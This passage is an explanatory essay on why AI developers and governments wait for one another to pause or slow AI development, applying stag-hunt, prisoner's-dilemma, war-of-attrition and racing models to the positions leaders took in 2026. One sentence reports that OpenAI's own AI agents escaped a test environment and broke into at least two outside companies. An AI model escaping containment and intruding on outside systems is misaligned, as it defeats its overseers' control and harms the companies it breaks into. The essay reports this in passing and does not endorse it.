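# Why AI developers and governments wait for one another to act on AI risk, and what could end the waiting

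## Who is waiting for whom, and the games that describe it

A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models and are known as frontier developers. During 2026, many of their executives and researchers said publicly that AI may soon advance too fast for society to adapt or for anyone to keep the systems under control. They discuss two kinds of restraint. A pause stops the training of more capable models for a set time or until some condition is met. A slowdown, which some authors call pacing, limits how fast capabilities advance, short of a pause.

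Few of these people propose that their own company do this alone. Developers say they would slow down if their rivals did, or if a government made everyone do it. Governments say they would regulate if rival governments did, or if the danger were clearer. Social scientists call this a collective action problem, in which every member of a group would gain if all of them acted, but each has some reason to hold back. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers several models of it. Reassurance is enough to end the waiting in some of these models, but in others a party would do better by racing even if it were sure of its rivals' restraint.

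### The exchange at Davos

On 20 January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, shared a stage at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. According to the Forum's transcript, Amodei thought AI might surpass people at everything in one to two years, perhaps a little longer. Hassabis had a timeline of five to ten years, and said that a pace slightly slower than that might be good, though it would take some coordination. Amodei said he preferred Hassabis's timeline, and later asked why the industry could not slow down to it. The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, told him he could just slow down. He answered that "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" under which both sides slowed.

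The plainest statement about a pause came from another panel that week, where Hassabis was asked whether he would advocate one if every company and every country joined in. He replied "I think so", according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*. The same article reports that Amodei agreed a slower pace would be "better for the world", and *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), presents that line as his answer to the question about a pause. The attribution to Amodei appears to be a mistake. Both the Forum's transcript and the transcript in Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026) attribute the line to Hassabis, who was replying to a closing remark by Beddoes. The two men's statements were therefore slightly narrower than the popular version. Hassabis would back a universal pause, while Amodei wished for more time and doubted that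 anyone could enforce an agreement with China.

Anthropic went further in June 2026, writing in *When AI builds itself* that it would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so "in a verifiable manner". Verification means checking that another party is doing what it promised.

Amodei also said in his reply at Davos that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the competition would be "between me and Demis", and he was very confident that the two of them could work it out. In his view, then, the hard obstacle was the rivalry between states, while company leaders could settle the rivalry between their companies.

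### Three relations of waiting

"Moving first" here means being the first to accept a restraint that puts one at a disadvantage. It differs from "first-mover advantage", the business term for the reward of bringing a product to market before anyone else. A developer that releases the best model first gains customers, revenue and a lead, but it may lose all of these to a competitor if it is the first to stop training. The same company can therefore hurry to release its models while waiting for others to accept restraint first.

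**Developer and developer.** For a developer, moving first means stopping or slowing its own training while rivals continue. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that no lab can ease off alone because of "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic similarly wrote that one lab could pause immediately, but that the main effect would be to change who the front-runner is.

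**Developer and regulator.** A developer moves first by accepting limits that no law yet requires. A regulator moves first by imposing a binding rule before the industry has agreed to one or an accident has shown the need for one. The July signatories want the US government to move first, at least in part. They asked it to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements, and governments for shared standards on when development should slow or stop.

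Congress, in turn, has largely left it to the developers to act. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, said in September that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China and that AI companies can regulate themselves, according to a Reuters report that Qi (2026) cites in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, described Congress as divided and inactive, and thought significant safety legislation unlikely before a major incident. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, criticized the developers' position after Anthropic's June essay. "In other words, you want the government to save us from... you," he wrote, as Outlook Business reported. However, Lehane also promised that OpenAI would work with other labs on voluntary standards, with or without government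 support.

**State and state.** A state that moves first holds back its own developers while a rival's carry on. In September 2026, Trump rejected calls for a slowdown, citing competition with China for leadership in AI, Garekar reported. The Chinese experts whom Qi interviewed for the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, thought the American call to slow down and the American refusal to stop were both meant to contain China. A government that sees an offer of mutual restraint as an attempt at containment has little reason to accept it. Even so, fear of catastrophe had by then put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump's next meeting with President Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

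A party's reason for waiting in one of these relations often comes from another. Johnson would leave safety to the companies because of China. The companies' employees want a government to act because of rival companies. Amodei was confident he could reach terms with Hassabis but still would not slow down, again because of China. OpenAI's plan of June 2026 similarly describes the incentives of commercial and national competition together as "hard to escape" and proposes an international organisation able to slow frontier development when necessary. Progress in one relation may therefore change little by itself. Even if every American developer agreed to pause, each could still cite China as a reason not to begin.

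### Pausing when the other side might not

Parties who want the same thing may still fail to get it, as a simple example shows. Suppose that two developers, A and B, each choose once between pausing and racing, without knowing the other's choice. In each cell of the table below, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are illustrative, and each includes everything the developer cares about, such as profit and its own chance of surviving a disaster.

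| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. It can be stable in this sense and still be bad for everyone. If B pauses, A gets 4 by pausing and 3 by racing, so A should pause. If B races, A gets 0 by pausing and 2 by racing, so A should race. The same is true for B. Both pausing and both racing are therefore equilibria, and there is a third, less stable one in which each side picks at random. Both developers would rather both pause than both race, but once both are racing, a developer that pauses alone falls from 2 to 0.

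Game theorists call this a stag hunt, or an assurance game. The first name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together, though any one of them can leave and catch a hare alone. Each party gets its best outcome when both show restraint and its worst when it alone does.

How sure must A be of B? Let *p* be the probability, in A's estimation, that B will pause. Pausing then brings A an average of 4*p*. Racing brings 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which simplifies to 2 + *p*. Pausing is at least as good when

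4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, that is, when *p* ≥ 2/3.

A developer that thinks its rival is 60% likely to pause will therefore race, since pausing is worth 2.4 to it and racing 2.6. It races even though it would prefer that both pause. The rival makes the same calculation, so both may race because each suspects that the other has doubts, even if both would have kept their word.

If the payoff of a lone racer rises from 3 to 5 and the other payoffs stay the same, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. If B pauses, A gets 5 by racing and 4 by pausing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by pausing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does. The same is true of B, so the only equilibrium is for both to race and receive 2 each, though both would prefer the 4 they would get if both paused. Reassurance doesn't help here, because a developer that is certain its rival will pause still gains by racing.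 The extra point it gets is the reward for free-riding, which means benefiting from others' restraint without exercising any.

The change from one game to the other is gradual. If a lone racer receives *T*, where *T* is less than 6, pausing is worthwhile when *p* is at least 2/(6 − *T*). The required confidence is 80% when *T* is 3.5 and 100% when *T* is 4. Above 4, no level of confidence is enough.

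The payoff of the lone pauser matters too. If it rises from 0 to 1 in the original table, the threshold drops from two thirds to one half. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, argues that the real American advantage is having about nine times China's AI computing power, a lead of several years, while the American lead in research is only a few months. On his account, the United States could run its frontier research below full speed, keep deploying AI, and lose fairly little even if China did not follow, which would make the lone pauser's payoff higher. If he is right, the United States needs less confidence that China will pause than American politicians suppose.

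The developers' own words fit the stag hunt better than the prisoner's dilemma, which is what Axios and Transformer both call the situation. Hassabis's "I think so" and Anthropic's conditional promise are what one would expect from developers that prefer joint restraint to racing alone. In a single-round prisoner's dilemma, a developer would race even if its condition were met.

One explanation is that the promise is insincere. The AI researcher Gary Marcus took this view of Anthropic, saying the company was promoting "an option they don't actually plan to take" with its stock market listing in mind, Outlook Business reported. Another is that the game depends on whether developers can see what their rivals are doing. Anthropic also warns in its essay that the incentive to "defect quietly" would be enormous, because whoever continued while the others paused could inherit the lead. If a developer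 raced openly, its rivals would soon race again and its payoff would fall back towards 2, but if it raced in secret, it might keep the 5. On this reading, the same companies face a prisoner's dilemma when they cannot observe one another and something closer to a stag hunt when they can, which would explain why Anthropic insists on verification.

The second explanation accounts for more of what the companies have said. But it doesn't fully answer Marcus's objection, because a company that promises to stop if all the others stop gives up nothing until they do.

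Which game firms are playing also depends on the size of the risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when the risk is low relative to the profit from advancing, a firm prefers to continue regardless of what its rival does. When the risk is high, it prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops. So two executives may disagree about which game they are playing simply because they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

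### Waiting for someone else to pay

In both versions of the table, a party that pauses alone gets the worst result. For some other tasks, one party's effort serves everyone, and the only dispute is over who will make it. The standard model is the war of attrition, in which delay harms everyone but each party gains if another gives way first. The biologist John Maynard Smith introduced its continuous-time form in 1974.

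The simplest version has two parties, and each loses *d* a month until one of them acts. When either acts, the monthly losses stop for both, but only the party that acts loses *c*. There is no discounting, so a loss next year counts as much as a loss today.

Suppose that B gives way at a steady rate *h*, so that in any short stretch of Δ months B acts with probability *h*Δ. A can act now, or wait for those Δ months and then act. Waiting costs A an extra *d*Δ. It also gives A a chance of *h*Δ of never having to pay *c*, a benefit worth *hc*Δ on average. If *hc* is larger than *d*, A should keep waiting, and if it is smaller, A should act at once. A is willing to do either only when the two are equal:

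*hc* = *d*, and therefore *h* = *d*/*c*.

The same reasoning applies to B, so in the symmetric equilibrium each party acts at rate *d*/*c*. The first action therefore comes at rate 2*d*/*c*, and the expected delay is *c*/(2*d*). If acting costs 12 and delay costs 1 a month, the wait lasts 6 months on average, with about a 14% chance that neither party has acted after a year.

On average, neither party gains anything by waiting. Each loses an average of 6 through delay and has an even chance of losing another 12 by acting in the end. Its expected loss is therefore 12, the same as if it had acted on the first day. Together they lose an average of 24, but would have lost only 12 if either had acted promptly.

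With more parties the wait grows longer. In a group of *n*, each member looks to the combined rate of the *n* − 1 others, and it is this combined rate that must equal *d*/*c*. Each member therefore gives way at the lower rate of *d*/((*n* − 1)*c*), and the expected delay becomes

(*n* − 1)*c*/(*nd*).

If ten parties face the same losses from acting and from waiting, the average wait is 10.8 months. Each party has less than a 1% chance of acting in a given month, compared with roughly 8% when there were two. The group loses 120 on average, but would lose only 12 if one party acted immediately.

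A war of attrition also has equilibria with no delay. If everyone knows that B will never act, A does best to act immediately, and the same holds with the roles reversed. A rule or custom that settles who should act can therefore end the waiting without changing anyone's payoffs. This could not work in a prisoner's dilemma, because the party assigned to act would still gain by not acting.

Lawmaking on AI within one country comes fairly close to this pattern, because a single legislature can bind every developer in its jurisdiction, and each then has less to fear from the others. Lehane describes a partial example. OpenAI has supported safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, and he argues that if states converge on common safeguards, they can create a de facto national baseline for Congress to adopt later. A state that legislates early takes on the political fight, and the rest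 of the country gets some of the protection. But he also says that state bills are no substitute for federal regulation, and no American law binds a lab in China.

Verification tools may fit as well, since a reliable way to check on a training run would be useful to every developer and government, whoever paid for it. Speaking out may also fit. On 4 June, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, and Sacks and Marcus scorned it for doing so. By the end of July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was telling reporters about "the need to pace it". Anthropic's example may not have been the only influence, because in the meantime OpenAI had disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two outside companies.

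A pause does not fit a game in which one player can solve the problem for everyone, because if one developer stops, the others go on training and the danger remains. Anthropic wrote that a meaningful pause would require several well-resourced labs, in several countries, to stop under the same conditions. A developer far ahead of the rest comes closest to an exception, since its stopping would hold the frontier in place until someone caught up. With rivals close behind, the delay would be short. Likewise, neither the United States nor China can halt the other's labs by halting its own.

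Developers and regulators are in unequal positions, because a government can restrain all the developers in its territory, while a developer can restrain only itself. Johnson claims that the companies can regulate themselves, which would require them to be able to hold back without a law. The employees who signed the July statement, many of whom work at the companies he has in mind, say that the companies cannot do this.

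## When rival developers would all gain from slowing down

The tables above used invented payoffs, and a small change to one payoff turned a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Economists and philosophers have tried to derive such payoffs from quantities that people can at least debate, such as the chance of a disaster, the value of a lead and the number of developers. Their models differ on whether developers could hold back without a law. Much of the difference comes from their assumptions about how dangerous AI is and whether a developer can respond when a rival changes speed.

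### Early models

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability *c* between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds its AI first, and that AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and each other team gets 1 − *e*. The "enmity" *e* is 0 for a team that does not mind who wins and 1 for a team that considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

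Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, even its own. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and then it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*), so the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*. The table gives the probability for *e* = 1 and μ = 2, and the results when teams know more.

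| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually raises the risk, except when teams know only their own capability and capability counts for much more than cutting corners. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team seldom wins against many others. With *e* = 0.5 and μ = 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%.

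When all capabilities are public in this model, the strongest team takes only as much care as its lead allows, so two teams that know they are evenly matched take almost no precautions. But every team chooses how much care to take only once, at the same moment, so none can slow down and see whether the others follow.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then all at OpenAI, described safe development as a collective action problem. They believed that many companies would themselves prefer a level of risk closer to what is best for society, but that competition pushed them away from it. They listed five things that make cooperation more likely: high trust, large shared gains from cooperating, small losses for a company that cooperates alone, small gains for one that exploits the others' cooperation, and large shared losses if nobody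 cooperates.

These correspond to the trust *p* and the four payoffs in the stag hunt table. The worse a race would be for everyone, the less developers have to trust one another before pausing. If the payoff from joint racing falls from 2 to 1, for example, the confidence a developer needs falls from two thirds to one half.

Askell and her co-authors also warned that their analysis assumed some advantage in being first, which may not exist, since later entrants can copy the leader's research and wait for clearer regulation. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci find in *AI Safety and Competition* (2026) that competition can lead firms either to release AI too early or to hold back to learn from a rival's experiments.

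### A race in which firms can respond

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that each choose a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing) at every moment. A firm that pauses can start again, which it could not do in their earlier *Racing to Ruin*. Each firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which stands for something like progress in safety research or the readiness of institutions, advances at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1.

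There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once it is above, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits can happen at any time. Moving further above the threshold never lowers the hazard rate and may raise it. Because the danger comes from being above the threshold, it continues during a pause until safety catches up.

Before any disaster, firm *i* earns profit at the rate

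exp(α*A*ᵢ − β*A*ⱼ), with α > β > 0,

where *A*ᵢ is its own capability and *A*ⱼ its rival's. Its own progress raises its profit and its rival's progress lowers it, but when both advance together both earn more. Firms discount future profits at rate *r*, and development itself costs nothing.

Suppose the firms are level and exactly on the threshold. If both pace, meaning that they advance at speed *g* along with safety, their profits grow at *g*(α − β) without risk. For each unit of current profit, this future is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)). If both race, profits grow faster, at α − β, but capability pulls away from safety. Fudenberg and Koh sum up the changing danger along that path in an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing exactly as valuable as it is. Calling it λ, racing is worth 1/(*r* − (α − β) + λ). Pacing is at least as good for both firms when

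λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the growth in profit that the two firms give up by pacing together. A higher cutoff applies to a firm whose rival will race whatever happens. The rival's progress hurts it in any case, so by slowing to *g* it gives up growth at the full rate of (1 − *g*)α. Slowing down is worth that price only if

λ > (1 − *g*)α,

and only if the firm is ahead, because the danger depends on the more advanced of the two.

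The two cutoffs divide the possibilities into three regions. Below the lower cutoff, racing is an equilibrium, but permanent pacing from a tie on the threshold is not. Both firms also earn more by racing together than by pacing together, which makes this what game theorists call deadlock rather than a prisoner's dilemma. The firms have no shared interest in a slowdown, though the public may badly want one. In the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), joint safety is also better for the players only when the risk of disaster exceeds about 13%. Two players who always play safe expect 59 points each, while two who always play unsafe each expect 68 points multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster.

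Between the cutoffs, the firms are in a stag hunt, where racing and pacing are both equilibria and both firms prefer pacing. Above the upper cutoff, pacing is still an equilibrium but constant racing is not, because a leader would gain by keeping to the threshold for a while even if its rival never slowed.

These results cover strategies that depend only on the current positions of the firms and the threshold. The lower cutoff still matters if firms can also react to past behaviour. As long as the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, firms can then sustain joint pacing exactly when it is worth at least as much to them as joint racing, by threatening to race forever if either one departs from the agreed pace.

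### What slowing down costs the leader

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle region with α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 1/2, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. They set the danger so that the effective hazard is 0.9, between the two. If the firms start tied on the threshold, each gets 0.4 per unit of current profit if both pace and 0.3448 if both race.

Suppose one firm is on the threshold with a capability of 0.20, and its rival is behind with 0.10. If the leader races, it gets 0.3448. If it paces, the rival keeps racing and catches up after 0.2 units of time. If the rival still doesn't slow down, the former leader has to race too, without its lead, and gets a total of 0.3396, which is less than if it had raced from the start. So the leader should not slow down for a rival that always races. But if the rival also paces after catching up, the leader gets about 0.370, which is more than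 it gets by racing.

In this example, slowing down lowers the value of the leader's future profits by 1.5% if the rival doesn't join and raises it by about 7% if the rival does. The leader gains on average if it sees more than about a 17% chance of the rival joining, far less than the two thirds required in the earlier table. This result depends on the lead being small and on the leader seeing at once what its rival does. With a lead of 0.5 instead of 0.1, the rival would take so long to catch up that the leader would lose money by slowing down immediately, even if the rival were certain to join.

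How far the firms start from safety also matters. Two firms that are level with each other and slightly above the threshold can pause until safety catches up. If they are far above it, they do better to keep racing, because a long pause means much lost growth and continued exposure to disaster. An agreement that would hold early in a race may therefore fail later, even if the hazard at each distance stays the same.

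Faster progress on safety favours pacing because it lets firms that pace grow faster. With a constant hazard of 0.45 above the threshold, and α and β as before, the lower cutoff is 0.5 when *g* is 0.5, and the firms can only race. When *g* is 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and constant racing is no longer an equilibrium. If the hazard rises with distance, faster safety progress also makes racing less dangerous, but this effect is weaker than the effect on growth. But if the hazard is proportional to distance, racing remains an equilibrium at low enough risk, however close *g* comes to 1.

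Patience also helps, because a firm with a lower discount rate gives more weight to future danger. Much of the danger lies in the future, since capability moves further ahead of safety the longer a race lasts. If the hazard is the same however far ahead capability is, patience doesn't change the cutoffs.

### Disagreement, motives and safety work

Both firms in this model know the hazard and agree on it, but real developers do not. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), an essay by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have put the risk of AI takeover at 10% or more, while Sam Altman has said only that it is "not zero". If one firm in the example above believed the effective hazard was 0.4 and the other believed it was 0.9, the first would prefer to race whatever its rival did. The second would be willing to pace if its rival did too,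 but its estimate is too low to justify slowing down against a rival that always races, so it would also race.

Fudenberg and Koh also assume that firms care only about profit, so a disaster matters to them only because it ends their profits. They note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted some of the harm to society. Askell and her colleagues also treat a company that cares only about profit as the worst case, and they worry that treating companies this way could encourage them to act like it. They expect companies' other motives to rarely work against responsible development.

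That seems too hopeful. Enmity, in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, is such a motive. With μ = 2 and five teams that know neither their own capabilities nor each other's, halving enmity (*e*) from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk of disaster from 60% to 20%. A developer that thinks its rivals are reckless, or would misuse the technology, may race for reasons unrelated to profit. One reader of the LessWrong essay suggested that leaders may also race because they hope a superintelligent AI will arrive soon enough to save them from ageing.

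Finally, Fudenberg and Koh's model assumes that firms don't affect how fast safety advances. In practice, developers do much of the safety research, using the same staff and chips they use to improve capability. A race that draws staff and chips away from safety would lower *g* and make pacing harder to sustain.

### More than two developers

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model this competition for resources in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. In the model, each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety. Splitting the same total resources among more firms leads them to put a larger share into speed and makes a catastrophe more likely if AGI arrives.

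When the number of competing firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well join and hope to win. Bueno de Mesquita adds that firms in this position may want regulation for selfish reasons, since a common limit would relieve the pressure on all of them to race. This gives some reason to think a company can be sincere in asking for a slowdown while it keeps racing.

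Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts numbers on the effect of adding labs. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power for capability research, and a lab that arrives earlier has better odds of winning a commercial prize. A disaster at any lab ruins them all. Each lab therefore weighs the danger that a month's delay would remove against what the month would cost it. If a common rule slows every lab equally, nobody loses ground and a month costs only the monthly discount rate, *r*. For *N* labs acting separately, delay is worthwhile only if it removes hazard of at least

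*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

Here κ measures how strongly early arrival improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. The first term is *Nr* because a lab counts only its own share of the danger it creates for everyone. The second term comes from competition for the prize. With three labs, *r* = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the requirement is about 8.3% a month, 33 times the requirement under a common rule.

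The next table gives the results for the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human experts in every field.

| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Three labs, prize does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
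| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

These figures are not forecasts, because the 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that three labs would spend half their computing power on research. The direction of the effect is better supported than its size. If each new lab adds its own danger instead of sharing a fixed total, labs may slow down as their number grows, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, up to five labs.

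In the second row, the contest for the prize appears to drive most of the race, although its measured share depends on the order of the changes. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If labs first count all the danger they create, then removing the contest accounts for only 39% of the gap.

Safety work has a mixed effect here. When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the risk falls from 75% to 53.6%, but the labs also increase capability research from 50% to 75% because safer development makes speed less risky for them. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, firms can follow a safety threshold as it moves, and faster safety progress lets them advance faster without risk.

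The labs in Gan's model, like the teams in the 2013 model, choose once and cannot respond to one another. If all of them kept to the pace set by the common rule, each would gain by speeding up, so a voluntary pledge to keep that pace would fail. Gan's race is therefore a prisoner's dilemma with many possible speeds. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can sustain similar restraint because each knows that the other would respond to a breach. But that model has only two firms, so it cannot show whether such a threat would hold among five.

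The ability to respond also changes the effect of knowing about a rival's progress. In the 2013 model, knowing that a rival is close leads a team to take more risks. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, seeing a rival's progress promptly lets a developer respond to secret racing, and the prospect of that response discourages it.

### Whether racing is the only equilibrium

The case for racing assumes the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, according to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which disputes the assumption. The LessWrong essay shows how much depends on the size of the risk. Let winning be worth *W*, let a catastrophe cost *D*, and let *q* be the probability that the winner loses control of its AI. If neither side builds, both get 0. A side that builds alone expects (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, which is less than 0 when

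*q* > *W*/(*W* + *D*).

Above this level of risk, a developer would rather match its rival's restraint than exploit it, which makes the game a stag hunt. The level is 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if catastrophe is 99 times as bad.

But the risk does not deter a developer whose rival is already building. In the essay's model, the probability of catastrophe is *q* whether one side builds or both do, so joining the race only improves the odds of winning it. Racing therefore remains an equilibrium unless catastrophe is certain. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of the race between the United States and China, has a similar "cancellation effect". Fudenberg and Koh's model has an upper cutoff because its leader can reduce the danger for a time by slowing down. That seems plausible for a developer with a clear lead, but less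 so for one of several that are about equally advanced.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) gives a bleaker analysis, placing AI among problems such as overgrazing and arms races. It proves that the only equilibrium is for every developer to race if two conditions hold: each developer does better by racing whatever the others do, and all of them would prefer joint restraint to joint racing. Earlier versions also claimed, as part of the theorem, that this outcome persists over time. A correction in November 2026 reduced that claim to a hypothesis and added a proof that the threat of renewed racing can sustain restraint if developers are patient enough and likely enough to detect a breach.

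The theorem is correct, but its two conditions essentially define a prisoner's dilemma, so its relevance depends on whether AI development meets them. For the first condition, Dasdan argues informally that a developer racing against restrained rivals could capture the whole market, and that one holding back while others race would become obsolete. For the second, Dasdan argues that the winner of a hasty race faces the same catastrophe as everyone else, which could make even winning a net loss.

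These arguments conflict. If winning a hasty race is worth less than nothing, a developer whose rivals are holding back should hold back too, and the first condition fails. Both conditions can hold only at intermediate levels of risk, high enough to make joint racing worse than joint restraint but low enough that a developer still gains by racing alone. Dasdan now says it is an open question whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that for states, a race to superintelligence is an assurance game, which they call a "trust dilemma".

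In Fudenberg and Koh's model, that intermediate range disappears when the firms can see each other's progress. They either prefer to race or can sustain pacing, because neither can race alone for long before the other responds.

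## Why each developer would rather slow down second

Joint pacing works in that model because each firm sees at once when the other speeds up. Real developers find out late, and they may doubt that a rival would slow down even if it knew they had done so. Fudenberg and Koh studied both problems in *Racing to Ruin* (July 2026). They found that a firm willing to stop may still earn more by letting the other stop first, and that under some conditions the temptation to wait keeps both firms racing until disaster.

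### When each firm sees the other stop

Two firms advance their technology at the same fixed speed until they choose to stop, and a firm that stops can never restart. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While at least one firm is still advancing, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the danger is over, and they keep earning profits from the technology they have.

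A firm whose rival has stopped for good at the same level of technology can raise all its future profits by some percentage if it advances alone a little longer, but it also risks losing them. It should continue until the growth rate of its profits is no longer higher than the hazard. Fudenberg and Koh prove that in any equilibrium, neither firm goes past the level of technology at which this happens, provided that each sees immediately when the other stops and that both firms are rational, know this about each other, know that the other knows it, and so on.

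The proof works backwards from the last firm to stop. Suppose that one firm has already stopped and the other reaches the ceiling. The second firm gains nothing by advancing further alone, so it stops too. If both are still racing when they reach the ceiling, each knows that the other will see it stop and immediately do the same. If it raced on instead, it would lose by going past the ceiling even in the best case, where its rival did not advance. So both stop. The same reasoning applies to any number of firms, because each one that stops can count on the others to follow.

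Seeing each other clearly keeps these firms from racing forever, but they can still race long enough to make a disaster likely. In one of the paper's examples, each firm earns a share of a prize that grows with its own technology, while the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at rate 0.4. If the firms always split the prize evenly, they stop after about one unit of time, with a 22% chance of a disaster by then. If a firm that is one unit ahead takes 73% of the prize instead, they may race for about 3.5 units, and the chance of a disaster rises to 78%.

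Stopping second has an advantage even here. Fudenberg and Koh construct an equilibrium in which both firms expect the same one to stop first. The firm that stops second never earns less than the first. When small differences in technology have a large effect on market shares, it also continues for a while after the first stops and ends up ahead.

The ceiling depends on a stop being permanent and ending the danger. If firms could restart, threats to resume racing could keep a race going past the ceiling, or keep firms stopped well before it. If the danger lasted after a stop, a firm would weigh only the danger it added by going further, so a severe but constant hazard would no longer stop the race. Higher background risk could prolong the race, because the firms would have less of a future to protect.

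### When news of a stop arrives late

Now suppose that when one firm stops, the other finds out only after a random delay. This detection lag averages 1/ω, where ω is the speed of monitoring. To isolate the effect of delay, Fudenberg and Koh use an example in which the firms have already reached the ceiling, so they would stop at once if there were no lag. As before, α is the growth in profit from a firm's own progress, β is the loss from its rival's, and *r* is the discount rate. Racing carries a constant hazard λ, which is greater than α.

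For each unit of current profit, a firm's future is worth:

- 1/(*r* + λ − α + β) if both firms race forever, a value called V_R
- 1/(*r* + λ + β) if it stops and its rival never finds out
- 1/*r* if both stop now

A firm whose stop goes unnoticed does worst of all. Its own technology no longer improves, its rival's progress keeps eating into its profit, and the danger continues. If the rival does find out, it stops too, since it is past the ceiling. The firm that stops first therefore starts in the second situation and moves to the third at rate ω, which makes stopping first worth

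V_S = (1 + ω/*r*)/(*r* + λ + β + ω).

The top of the fraction adds the firm's current profit to the chance, per unit of time, of reaching a safe joint stop worth 1/*r*. The bottom adds up the rates at which the waiting period loses value or ends. Stopping first beats racing forever if V_S is greater than V_R, that is, if

(1 + ω/*r*)(*r* + λ − α + β) > *r* + λ + β + ω.

Multiplying out and cancelling leaves ω(λ − α + β)/*r* > α, so the minimum monitoring speed is

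*r*α/(λ − α + β).

Fudenberg and Koh set *r* = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25. Racing forever is then worth about 1.18, a stop that the rival never notices 0.74, and a joint stop 10. The minimum monitoring speed is 1/15, which means an average lag of 15 units of time. (These values break the paper's own condition that *r* exceed α − β, but the formulas hold without it.)

That requirement is very lenient. A race in this example lasts one unit of time on average before disaster, so with an average lag of 15 the rival has about a 6% chance of finding out in time. Stopping first is still as good as racing, because a joint stop is worth more than eight times as much as a race. The required speed rises if firms gain more from their own progress or are less patient. It falls if racing is more dangerous or a rival's progress does more damage, because both make an endless race less attractive.

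When monitoring is slower than the minimum, racing forever becomes an equilibrium. Stopping together is still an equilibrium if each firm is confident that the other will stop at the same moment.

### The reward for waiting

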